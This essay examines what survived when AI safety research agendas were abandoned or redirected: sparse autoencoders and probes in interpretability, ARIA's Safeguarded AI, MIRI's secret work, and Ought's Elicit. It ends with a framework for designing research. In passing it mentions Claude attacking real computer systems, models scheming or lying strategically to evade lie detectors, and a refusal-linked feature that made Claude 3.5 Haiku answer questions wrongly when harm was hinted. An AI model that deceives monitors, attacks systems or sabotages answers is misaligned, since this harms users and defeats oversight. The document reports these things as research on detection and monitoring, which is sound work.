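Neuronpedia, an open web tool where anyone can type a sentence and see which latents fire, has outlasted the enthusiasm for SAEs. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released the J++ lens, a tool for reading the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. The lens, which is not an SAE, estimates how small changes at each layer would affect the model's output and averages these estimates over many pieces of text. Neuronpedia could display it because the site's basic service, letting people inspect a model without installing anything, doesn't depend on one method.

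The evidence for Gemma Scope is weaker. Google DeepMind released a second version for its Gemma 3 models later in December 2025, but it must have done most of the work before announcing the change, so the release is little evidence of demand. The first version's best-documented use was in the research that produced the negative results. While choosing latents for their probes, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting question marks. They corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe that ended up performing best. They point out that people can check a dataset this way with an open model's SAEs, then use the data on a larger model that has none. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without SAEs.

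SAEs also remain in use at Anthropic, where Kevin Der and colleagues called them "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. Google DeepMind and Nanda both think SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of but poor at detecting concepts people can already name. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, illustrate this kind of discovery with related methods. They gave 129 multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the wrong answers to a single learned feature associated with refusal, and suppressing that feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

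Steering and probing have the strongest record of practical use, as the audit shows. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked and expect them to be useful on leading models as monitors that need little compute. Anthropic's newer tools include some that translate Claude's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

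The concept of a circuit, a set of components whose connections explain a particular behaviour, survived even as researchers changed which components they used. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as SAE latents do, and built a system for tracing circuits directly through neurons. Superposition also survived as the standard explanation that researchers argue for or against, but it may turn out to be wrong in important cases.

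The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic stayed together and took on new problems. Google DeepMind's researchers now want to be able to determine why a model did something harmful, for instance whether it was scheming or confused. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has investigated incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems. Joshua Engels, who helped lead the study by Kantamneni and colleagues as a trainee in Nanda's group at MATS, later co-wrote Google DeepMind's post announcing the change. Google DeepMind says that its researchers' skills transfer well, especially their experience working with activations and testing explanations when the correct answer is unknown. The team is judging its own success, but Anthropic's investigations are independent evidence that others want these skills.

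The change in work was also fairly small. A person who goes from SAEs to steering vectors still works on the same models with much of the same software, so the case can't show how well interpretability researchers would do in a very different field, such as drafting international treaties.

### How much of this needed the original bet?

Steering and probing would mostly have existed without the bet on full reverse-engineering, so they add little to the value left over from it. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described linear probes for neural networks in 2016, and making a steering vector requires subtracting one list of numbers from another. Some researchers developed these methods without believing that anyone would ever understand a whole network.

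The bet on full reverse-engineering deserves more credit for the SAEs, the collections of them and much of Neuronpedia, because few people would have funded these without the hope that latents were the pieces they were looking for. It also produced the negative results, which gave later researchers reason to try a probe first. But the more a byproduct depended on the bet, the narrower its uses have been since.

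It is harder to tell how much the researchers' training depended on the goal of full reverse-engineering. An ordinary machine-learning job would have taught them to run careful experiments, but probably not how to work with a model's activations. Some may have joined the field because full understanding was such an attractive goal, in which case a modest programme on probes would have trained fewer of them, but nobody has measured this.

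If a funder in 2023 had paid the same number of people to work only on probes and steering, those researchers would probably have had the method for the Sonnet 4.5 audit in time. They might have missed the refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since a probe requires somebody to choose a concept first. The bet on full reverse-engineering therefore seems to have left lasting value, but considerably less than a list of everything the teams still use would suggest.

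### Should they have seen it coming?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks what survived did not justify the effort. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he wrote that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable" and that he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021 for this reason. He blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the approach's dominance.

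Hendrycks deserves credit for recording his doubts in advance. But an ambitious agenda may be worth funding even if it will probably fail. His objection to the dominance of one method is stronger, because putting more people on the same method has diminishing returns. Smith and colleagues also suspected that the field had put too much into SAEs. A funder could have supported the agenda and still objected to how many people were pursuing it with the same tool.

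Google DeepMind's admission about 2024 also partly supports him. The team says it learned little in either direction during its first six months of work on SAEs, because it was improving reconstruction instead of testing whether SAEs were useful. Its new rules, such as starting in a promising setting and limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks, are meant to prevent this.

Others think the teams gave up too much. Richard Ngo objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from fundamental discoveries. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues more narrowly that improving people's understanding of a model is different from improving a score such as the rate of deception, and that projects often do one without the other. Interpretability researchers who compete on scores have to do the extra work of studying activations, while their competitors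 don't. The projects that survive will be those that beat simple baselines, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. Yogesh also warns that a tool which translates activations into text can describe thoughts the model never had.

The history of SAEs shows that this danger is real. Their main strength is finding things nobody was looking for, which a test for a concept chosen in advance doesn't measure. But a proxy task can measure discovery. In an experiment Google DeepMind cites, one group gave a model a hidden goal and another group, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. This tests understanding and has a clear right answer. A team can avoid the trap by choosing such tests, though it will be under constant pressure to choose easier ones. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector that catches only models which write "I should lie now" could do perfectly on a benchmark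 and miss every strategic lie.

### The return of the neuron

Google DeepMind's change of course looks less final now than it did in December 2025. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that led them to abandon neurons. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find that evidence.

In a 2023 Anthropic study, the typical neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could explain it. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Jobs that looked unrelated often began as one job that spread. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", later also responded to "diy", and eventually responded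 to "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent. A neuron that responded to both cats and cars was apparently detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by a different method. They studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied which inputs make it fire. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking program and the writer of the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the name John in both cases, for John the Ripper and for Saint John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

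Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many of a neuron's weak responses are included. Goodfire also has a stake in the answer. According to *Media Monitor*, the Stanford researcher Chris Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

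*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion from Goodfire, has since provided firmer evidence. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the Qwen model's specialised sections to zero raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

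These results mainly concern the first half of the original bet, that a network consists of understandable pieces. The second half was that people can explain behaviour by how those pieces interact, and that may be no easier than before. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each word or part of a word to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer, as Arora and colleagues' circuits suggest, but a complete account of the model would have to cover them all.

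Simple methods also still work better for some practical tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even if neurons are the right units for analysing a model, Google DeepMind's reason for using a linear probe when the target is known still applies.

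The bet on full reverse-engineering is therefore better described as set aside than refuted, and part of it is now easier to pursue. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure. AI agents can now run experiments on neurons and write descriptions that predict fairly well when those neurons will fire. A team that kept its software, its old experiments and a few people who remember them could return to the problem quickly. Cammarata traces the idea about spreading jobs to a forgotten subsection of a 2021 paper.

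If Cammarata is right, the concept of superposition has had bad effects as well as good ones. It gave researchers a clear reason to build SAEs, but it also led many of them to stop looking at neurons for several years. Unlike an unused dataset, a mistaken concept can keep misdirecting research after the agenda that produced it has ended.

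## What survived when ARIA, MIRI and Ought changed course?

Three other organisations moved further from their original plans than the interpretability teams did. ARIA, the British public research agency, cancelled the machine-learning part of a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, gave up most of its technical research and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Ought, a smaller non-profit, began with experiments on reasoning and later created a company that sells a research assistant.

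### ARIA's plan and its assumptions

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, with £59 million to spend by the end of 2027. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, describes the original aim as showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper". For an electricity grid, the scheme would work roughly like this:

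1. Engineers and AI systems write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about.
2. They write a specification, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout.
3. A powerful AI inside a secure facility designs a controller for the grid, together with a certificate that the controller meets the specification.
4. The gatekeeper checks the certificate, and only a controller that passes leaves the facility.
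5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares the real grid with the model and can hand over to a simple backup.

The scheme relies on certificates being much easier to check than to find. A proof that a system always settles down, for example, may need only a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest, as the energy of a swinging pendulum does. Finding such a quantity for a large grid may be extremely hard, so the AI does that part, and people need to trust only the checker. The guarantee still covers only the model and the specification, so a correct proof won't protect against trees falling on power lines if the engineers forgot to account for them.

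ARIA divided the work into three technical areas, which rested on different assumptions.

| Area | Purpose | Main assumption | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | Languages for models and specifications, software to store and check proofs, and ways for people to review them | AI can produce proofs that people will have reason to check | Expanded it |
| Machine learning | One £18 million grant to a non-profit that would develop AI able to use the toolkit | General-purpose AI would not learn these skills soon enough anyway | Cancelled the grant |
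| Applications | Trials in fields such as energy, clinical trials and telecoms | A working example could persuade others to deploy powerful AI through gatekeepers | Let the first projects finish, dropped the next round and turned to cybersecurity |

### Why ARIA cancelled the grant

David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that AI companies would soon develop many of the needed skills by default, and that he would more likely than not turn down every applicant. It had not occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it. The chief executive agreed.

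ARIA had anticipated the risk. In its June 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, it asked applicants to forecast how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI as well as their own work. But ARIA had no rule for what it would do if general progress accounted for most of the improvement, and stopping required a conversation with someone whose own project was not at stake.

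Stopping cost ARIA little because it had divided the grant into phases. It had paid up to five teams for three and a half months of planning but had not yet spent the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget. Some of the burden fell on the applicants, because a full proposal ran to 30 to 50 pages and needed conditional pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

Dalrymple's reason was a forecast based on a trend in how well models do software tasks. As later evidence, Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This result supports the forecast about writing code more directly than one about modelling an electricity grid.

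The programme's other disappointment did more damage to the original plan. If AI companies develop the skills themselves, a gatekeeper becomes cheaper to build, but Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's website, gives a related reason for redirecting the applications area: progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Once anyone can use such AI through an ordinary chat service, demonstrating a safer way to deploy it protects people only if developers choose that way or governments require it.

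### New uses for the toolkit

A program that checks proofs works the same way whatever the proof is about, so ARIA could give its toolkit a new purpose without anyone having to agree on gatekeepers. Dalrymple's leading idea was a firewall proven to work, which would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control now that their communications have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. A company can benefit from installing a verified firewall even if nobody else installs one.

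Cybersecurity also had a precedent in HACMS, a 2010s programme at the US defence research agency DARPA that put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The verified parts withstood sustained attack by expert hackers, but verifying them took a lot of labour. One of those parts, a small operating-system core called seL4, has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took about 20 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can greatly reduce that labour.

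No results yet show that the toolkit does this. ARIA's first call for cybersecurity teams closed in July 2026, but its *Safeguarded AI* funding page does not yet name the winners. Under a newer call, teams will build software in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks it, which should be a clear test of the toolkit. HACMS is good evidence that verified software resists attack, but its engineers did not use ARIA's toolkit.

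The toolkit was also tied to the cancelled grant, although it had separate contracts. Under the 2025 timetable, the machine-learning organisation was to approve the requirements for the toolkit's software in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in late summer 2027. When ARIA cancelled the grant, the toolkit lost its main intended user and its planned maintainer. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation and a community of contributors among the programme's open questions.

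Dalrymple's forecast may also weaken the case for the toolkit, because if AI agents will soon have the skills that the grant was meant to develop, they may also be able to write much of the toolkit's software. ARIA's best reply is that somebody still has to work out the underlying mathematics and decide how people should review a proof far too long to read. That is plausible for the theory and the interfaces, but less so for the database that stores the proofs. Dalrymple also hopes AI companies will train their models on the toolkit's problems, which would make the toolkit more useful but might speed up AI progress generally.

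One team in the old applications area interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. The interviews should be useful to anyone who wants to improve drug deliveries, though they do little to reduce the risk from AI.

### MIRI's secret research

In 2014 MIRI published its first technical agenda, Agent Foundations, an attempt to understand reasoning and goal-directed behaviour mathematically. In 2017 it began a separate push that soon became its largest research effort. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes this work only in outline. MIRI wanted to find entirely new foundations for optimisation, the search for good solutions. It hoped these would be as widely applicable as gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, but easier to understand and align. Researchers tested their ideas in software,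 much of it written in Haskell. Soares reported that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

MIRI kept most results secret unless it had a specific reason to release them. It feared that an insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that this might not be apparent for years. Researchers said they thought more freely in closed meetings because they did not have to worry beforehand about whether an idea might be dangerous. Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed ideas. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

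Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and the longer it waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it. He thought secrecy kept the choice open, since MIRI could always publish later. But that option is worth much less if the project fails, because the researchers then have little reason to spend months writing up ideas they no longer believe in.

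MIRI announced in December 2020 that the project had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Part of the problem was slow progress, since they thought they had limited time before somebody built human-level AI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved to different experiments.

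An outsider can learn very little from this result. A failed attempt to replace gradient descent would be a useful warning to the next team if they knew what MIRI had tried, but they know only that capable people worked on something in this area for more than three years and were disappointed. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, according to MIRI (2025), so the project probably cost several million dollars.

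Soares did mention one concrete byproduct. While working mainly on the new research, he came across a solution to the original version of an older Agent Foundations problem, about when an agent can trust a successor it designs. He said a paper would appear "soon. Or, at least, eventually." A research plan cannot count on such lucky finds. A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, recalled an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 as the right bet but wrote that it had produced "(essentially) nothing". Those dates do not quite match the research Soares described, so the comment may refer to a later phase or a different project.

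*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) gives better evidence of how secrecy affected a later MIRI team, which Soares mentored from 2022 to 2023. Members needed his approval to share what he told them with anyone outside the group. Because they were there to learn his way of thinking, they often could not tell which of their own ideas they were free to share. Kwa said that a conversation with an outside researcher late in the project revealed enough problems that he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

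Kwa, Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett all thought the group's research output was poor, but each had learned something. Gillen said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, and thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable. Kwa planned to move to interpretability and to methods for controlling untrusted AI. Barnett later joined MIRI's governance team. Members of the 2017 project may have gained as much, but there seems to be no comparable account from them.

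### The work MIRI published

MIRI's best-known ideas came from work outside the 2017 push. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had already published logical induction in 2016. *Embedded Agency* came out in 2018, but MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explains that it grew out of Garrabrant's reorganisation of the Agent Foundations agenda, which continued alongside the secret work.

Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. It treats each probability as a price in a market, where a share in a claim pays 1 if the claim turns out to be true. The prices are good if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can calculate such prices, though far too slowly for practical use. *Embedded Agency*, by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, concerns an agent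 that is part of the world it reasons about and so cannot hold a complete model of that world. The essay connects four problems this causes, including how an agent can safely delegate to a more capable successor and how it can keep its own parts from working against it.

Other people have used these ideas, though mostly people close to MIRI. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, extends logical induction from beliefs to decisions. Of the three, only Demski worked at MIRI at the time. Gillen describes how his group tried to design an agent that could plan to gather evidence. They found that the agent would have to predict its own future reasoning, which brought them to the questions that had led MIRI to logical induction. This suggests that the published work had identified a real difficulty, although Gillen's group was also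 at MIRI.

Soares wrote in 2018 that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to, because its purpose was to make people less confused. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, reviewed MIRI's published work from 2015 and 2016 with help from eight academics. It found relatively limited progress and thought the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support. It still increased MIRI's funding in 2017, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. Outsiders could disagree about this work because they could read it, whereas donors had to rely on their trust in MIRI when it came to the secret research.

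Anyone can still read MIRI's papers on agent foundations, but fewer people have probably been paid to develop the ideas since MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team in 2024. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a MIRI employee explained that its leaders no longer had enough hope in this research to support it, though the employee thought it was good that somebody did it. Another commenter reported that a new organisation for former members had raised only a little money. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) planned to continue the same research and asked readers for donations. Unlike some colleagues, Demski also thought that secrecy had slowed MIRI's research by cutting off feedback.

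### MIRI's turn to policy

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than it had expected. Its own failed research may have contributed to its pessimism about alignment. But a failure with an unknown cause is weak evidence that the whole problem is too hard, and people outside MIRI can't check how much weight this failure deserves.

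MIRI kept its reputation and some of its supporters. Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for stopping the race to build superintelligence, and MIRI's governance team has drafted an international agreement to stop that race. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. It also reports that 155 returning donors gave 62% of the $1.8 million MIRI raised from individuals, and 195 new donors gave the rest. MIRI later received another $12.9 million from two donors.

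The returning donors are evidence that an organisation can keep support through a complete change of strategy. But MIRI had been building its following since 2000, so their donations are not evidence that the 2017 research left anything behind, and they don't show that the new strategy works either. MIRI says several members of Congress told it the book had affected their thinking, but it thinks it is too early to judge the book's effect.

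### Ought and Elicit

Ought wanted to know whether people can answer a hard question by splitting it into small ones and giving each to someone who sees little of the rest. It called this factored cognition. Iterated amplification depends on a similar assumption, that a person with many limited helpers can do better than a person alone. If factored cognition works, people might also be able to supervise a very capable AI by checking its reasoning one small step at a time.

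Ought first tested the idea on people, because language models were not yet good enough. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment on short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. The method caught some bad arguments, because an argument for a false claim often contained a step that looked implausible by itself. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Errors compound across steps, so if each judge wrongly rejects 10% of valid steps, a sound five-step argument passes only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

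Ought expected larger factored cognition experiments, with more kinds of evidence and better instructions, to do better, and it did not conclude that the hypothesis was false. But language models were improving fast, and Ought began giving the small tasks to them instead of to people. It also started building Elicit, an assistant that finds research papers and extracts information from them. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued that developers should build AI systems out of reasoning steps that people can understand, instead of training them only to produce results that score well. Ought intended Elicit to show that this approach could make a useful product.

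Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) gives the best evidence that the original idea had some value. Researchers wrote programs that divided a question about a scientific paper into smaller questions for a language model. When an answer was wrong, they looked for the step that had failed and improved it, often by dividing it further. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, and from 53% to 70% at judging whether participants had followed their treatment. Part of the gain may have come from the attention people gave each task. The results show that the method made the models more useful, which is easier to show than that it would expose a model trying to deceive its supervisors.

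Elicit became a separate company from Ought in 2023 and raised $9 million. Its product still breaks up tasks. For example, it can answer the same small question about each paper and put the answers in a table. Ought also released a tutorial on factored cognition and free software for inspecting each step of a model's work. The software and the practice of breaking up tasks were both closely tied to the original agenda, so they can reasonably be called its byproducts.

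Their value for AI safety is much less certain. Several companies now sell AI research assistants, and some would have done so without Ought. Leading developers have also moved away from Ought's advice by training models to reason at length and rewarding them mainly for correct final answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that it had tried rewarding individual steps while developing its R1 model and given up, partly because it was hard to say what counts as a step or whether one is correct. Participants in Ought's 2020 experiment had disagreed about much the same thing. That makes the experiment a fairly good negative result, although DeepSeek seems to have found the problem independently.

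### Comparing the three

| | ARIA | MIRI's 2017 push | Ought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the plan changed | Others were likely to supply one part, and agreement on the scheme became less likely | Progress was too slow, for unknown reasons | Tests on people were unreliable, and language models offered a new way to continue |
| Openness | The toolkit is open source; the cancelled work would have been in a secure facility | Secret by default | Published experiments and code |
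| Could the parts be used separately? | Mostly, but the toolkit lost its planned maintainer | Unknown | Yes |
| What remained | An unfinished toolkit and some studies of possible uses | One reported solution and whatever the staff learned | A company, software and a useful negative result |

ARIA's case provides little evidence about residual value, even though ARIA appears to have kept the most. The toolkit had not failed, and ARIA cancelled the grant before the main work began, so the £18 million is money it did not spend. The case is better evidence for dividing a programme into parts with different assumptions, so that one can end while the others continue.

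The reason each project stopped also affected what was left. Better AI made ARIA's grant unnecessary but increased the demand for another part of its work, because people had more AI-written software to verify. Similarly, language models replaced Ought's human participants but made Elicit possible. MIRI's project didn't benefit in this way because it was an alternative to gradient descent, and every success of gradient descent made developers less likely to want one.

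The abandoned programmes in other sciences could not show whether secrecy destroys byproducts or only hides them from historians. In MIRI's case, the people with access to the secret work were disappointed too, so hiding is probably not the whole explanation. But they might have been just as disappointed if MIRI had published everything. The project was unusually ambitious, and a public version could have failed for the same reasons and produced papers that nobody read.

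Three cases are too few to tell these possibilities apart. Even if openness made no difference, the secret project would have had a one-in-three chance of leaving the least behind. The three also differ in size, age, subject and how far the work had gone when it stopped. And all of them involve an organisation that survived, or had a successor, and was willing to explain itself in public. An agenda whose staff took other jobs would be much harder to find, and might have left either nothing or a good dataset that was never published.

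## How can an agenda be designed so that its byproducts last?

ARIA, MIRI and Ought had already changed course when they learned which parts of their work would last. A team can ask which parts of its work would last before it starts, and act on the answer in six steps. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Write down every assumption the agenda needs | Reasoning |
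| List each planned output and the assumptions that output needs | Reasoning, and cases such as ARIA's toolkit |
| Do early the work that tests the bet cheaply or that other agendas also need | Reasoning, and some data from biology laboratories |
| Find a named user outside the agenda for each output | Historical cases |
| Set stopping rules | Reasoning, and mixed data from ARPA-E |
| Reserve money and time for documentation, release and handover | Data on cell collections, but almost none on software or datasets |

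### Assumptions and outputs

The lie-detector company's central bet, that probes on a model's activations can detect deception, contains five assumptions:

- models represent different kinds of deception similarly enough for one probe to catch them all
- nobody else, including AI agents, will produce an equally good detector first
- the detector will be ready while leading models are still the kind of network it can read
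- developers will run it, or will let outsiders read their models' activations
- the company's money will last until the work is finished.

The team imagines that the agenda has failed and estimates how likely each of these assumptions is to be the cause. For each output, it then estimates what share of the value would survive each kind of failure, leaving out any value that would have existed without the agenda. All the numbers here are invented.

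| Output | Hypothesis false (45%) | Others got there first (25%) | Too late (15%) | Nobody uses it (10%) | Money ends (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled dataset | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Probing library | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Definition of deception | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Trained staff | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.59 |

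The average is the sum of each share times the chance of that failure. For the dataset, this is 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.425.

The dataset keeps 0.6 of its value if the hypothesis is false, because other teams can use it to test different detectors. Researchers have reused real datasets in a similar way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built labelled datasets for their 2025 study of deception probes. Yoo and Skapars used four of them to show that a probe trained on one kind of deception can do badly on another (*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, 2026).

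The library keeps the least value because AI agents could soon write their own. A false hypothesis might also damage the definition, which separates error, flattery and deceit. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares models that deceive on instruction with models that do so unprompted, and finds that success at detecting deception doesn't guarantee success at controlling it, or the reverse. If "deception" covered several unrelated processes, the company would have to split its definition. The staff keep most of their value, but because of the pivot penalty, they would keep less the further they had to move from their current work.

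A byproduct that keeps a larger share of its value after a failure can still be worth less than another. If the library's full value is 10 and the training's is 3, the library is worth 2.4 after a failure and the training only 1.8, even though the training keeps 60% of its value on average and the library 24%.

A team shouldn't take a difference of 0.05 between two averages seriously. The table is more useful for finding outputs that, like the library, depend on nearly every assumption behind the main bet. It also helps the team consider what would let an output survive without the rest of the agenda, as ARIA's toolkit survived the cancelled grant.

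### Which work to do first

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, used to do the easy parts of a project first. When he reached the hard part, he often hit a fundamental obstacle and had to discard most of his work. In an essay that treats research as a stochastic decision process (a series of choices with uncertain results), he recommends doing first whatever reduces uncertainty fastest.

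His rule applies to a project whose parts must all succeed. Suppose a task takes time T and succeeds with probability p, and that if it is going to fail, the failure can show itself at any moment. Its failure rate is then

λ = −ln(p) / T

and the team should do the tasks in descending order of λ. A task that probably fails should come early because it may make the rest unnecessary, and so should a quick one, because little time is lost if it fails.

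Steinhardt's own example has an easy task that takes half an hour and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one that takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The hard task has a slightly higher failure rate (0.23 per hour, against 0.21), so it should go first. But if a failure only becomes apparent at the end of a task, tasks should be ordered by (1 − p)/T, the chance of failure divided by the time the task takes, and the easy task should go first. Starting with the easy task saves 24 minutes on average, because there is a 10% chance that it fails and the four-hour task can be skipped. Starting with the hard one saves 18 minutes, from a 60% chance of skipping the half-hour task.

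Suppose the first stage of the lie-detector agenda has three parts:

| Task | Weeks | Chance of success | Failure rate per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on public datasets whether a probe transfers to new kinds of deception | 2 | 40% | 0.458 |
| Write the probing library | 8 | 95% | 0.006 |
| Label 20,000 conversations | 20 | 95% | 0.003 |

If failures show only at the end of a task, this order takes an average of 12.8 weeks before the team either finishes or gives up. Writing the library first, then labelling, and testing transfer last takes an average of 28.8 weeks. The second order is tempting because the team would have a lot to show for its first six months.

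Under Steinhardt's rule, work done before a failure counts as mostly wasted, which is wrong for an output that still has value after a failure. The team can correct this by subtracting that value from the task's length. If the labels would still be worth 15 weeks' work to other people after a failure, only 5 of the 20 weeks are at risk. The labels' failure rate then rises to 0.010, so they should come before the library. The transfer test still comes first by a wide margin. If the labels would be worth more than 20 weeks' work even after a failure, the team should make them whatever the test's result.

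A team can often learn whether a task will work without completing it. Steinhardt calls this de-risking, and recommends doing it for every part of a project before carrying out any part. The company could have two people label the same 200 conversations and see how often they agree. It could also measure a ceiling, the best result possible if one hard part were solved. Yoo and Skapars did this by training probes directly on each kind of deception they wanted to catch. If those had failed too, there would have been little point in working on transfer.

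The right time to build tools is harder to determine. A library built early speeds up all the work after it, but a team that waits will know better what the library should do. If the team wants outside users, waiting also lets those users say what they need.

The rule is mathematically sound, but the numbers put into it are guesses. Steinhardt reports that he went from little progress in over a year to finishing a project every four months, but he changed other habits too. *Exploit or Explore?* provides more systematic evidence from structural-biology laboratories in the Protein Structure Initiative. Its simulations suggest that the laboratories' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not spent some effort finding out which projects were promising. Those laboratories could try to solve one protein's structure and soon see whether they had succeeded. Alignment researchers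 seldom get such clear answers, so they may gain less from this kind of exploration.

### Robustly useful settings

The ordering rule assumes that a team knows what its tasks are. For more exploratory work, Google DeepMind recommends starting in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable under several theories of how research could help. Such a setting usually resembles future systems in some important way and is likely to contain both surprising behaviour and good proxy tasks. Its examples include:

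- how models work through long chains of reasoning, where many standard interpretability methods break down
- deception and other worrying behaviour by models that people actually use
- whether models have anything like goals, beliefs or intentions
- a proxy task that is already known to be good, studied in much more depth.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind says that work in a promising setting "stands a good shot at remaining useful" as plans change. This reasoning resembles the case for a portfolio and has the same weakness: one surprise could make many of the listed settings less useful at once, because nearly all of them assume that future AI will resemble today's language models.

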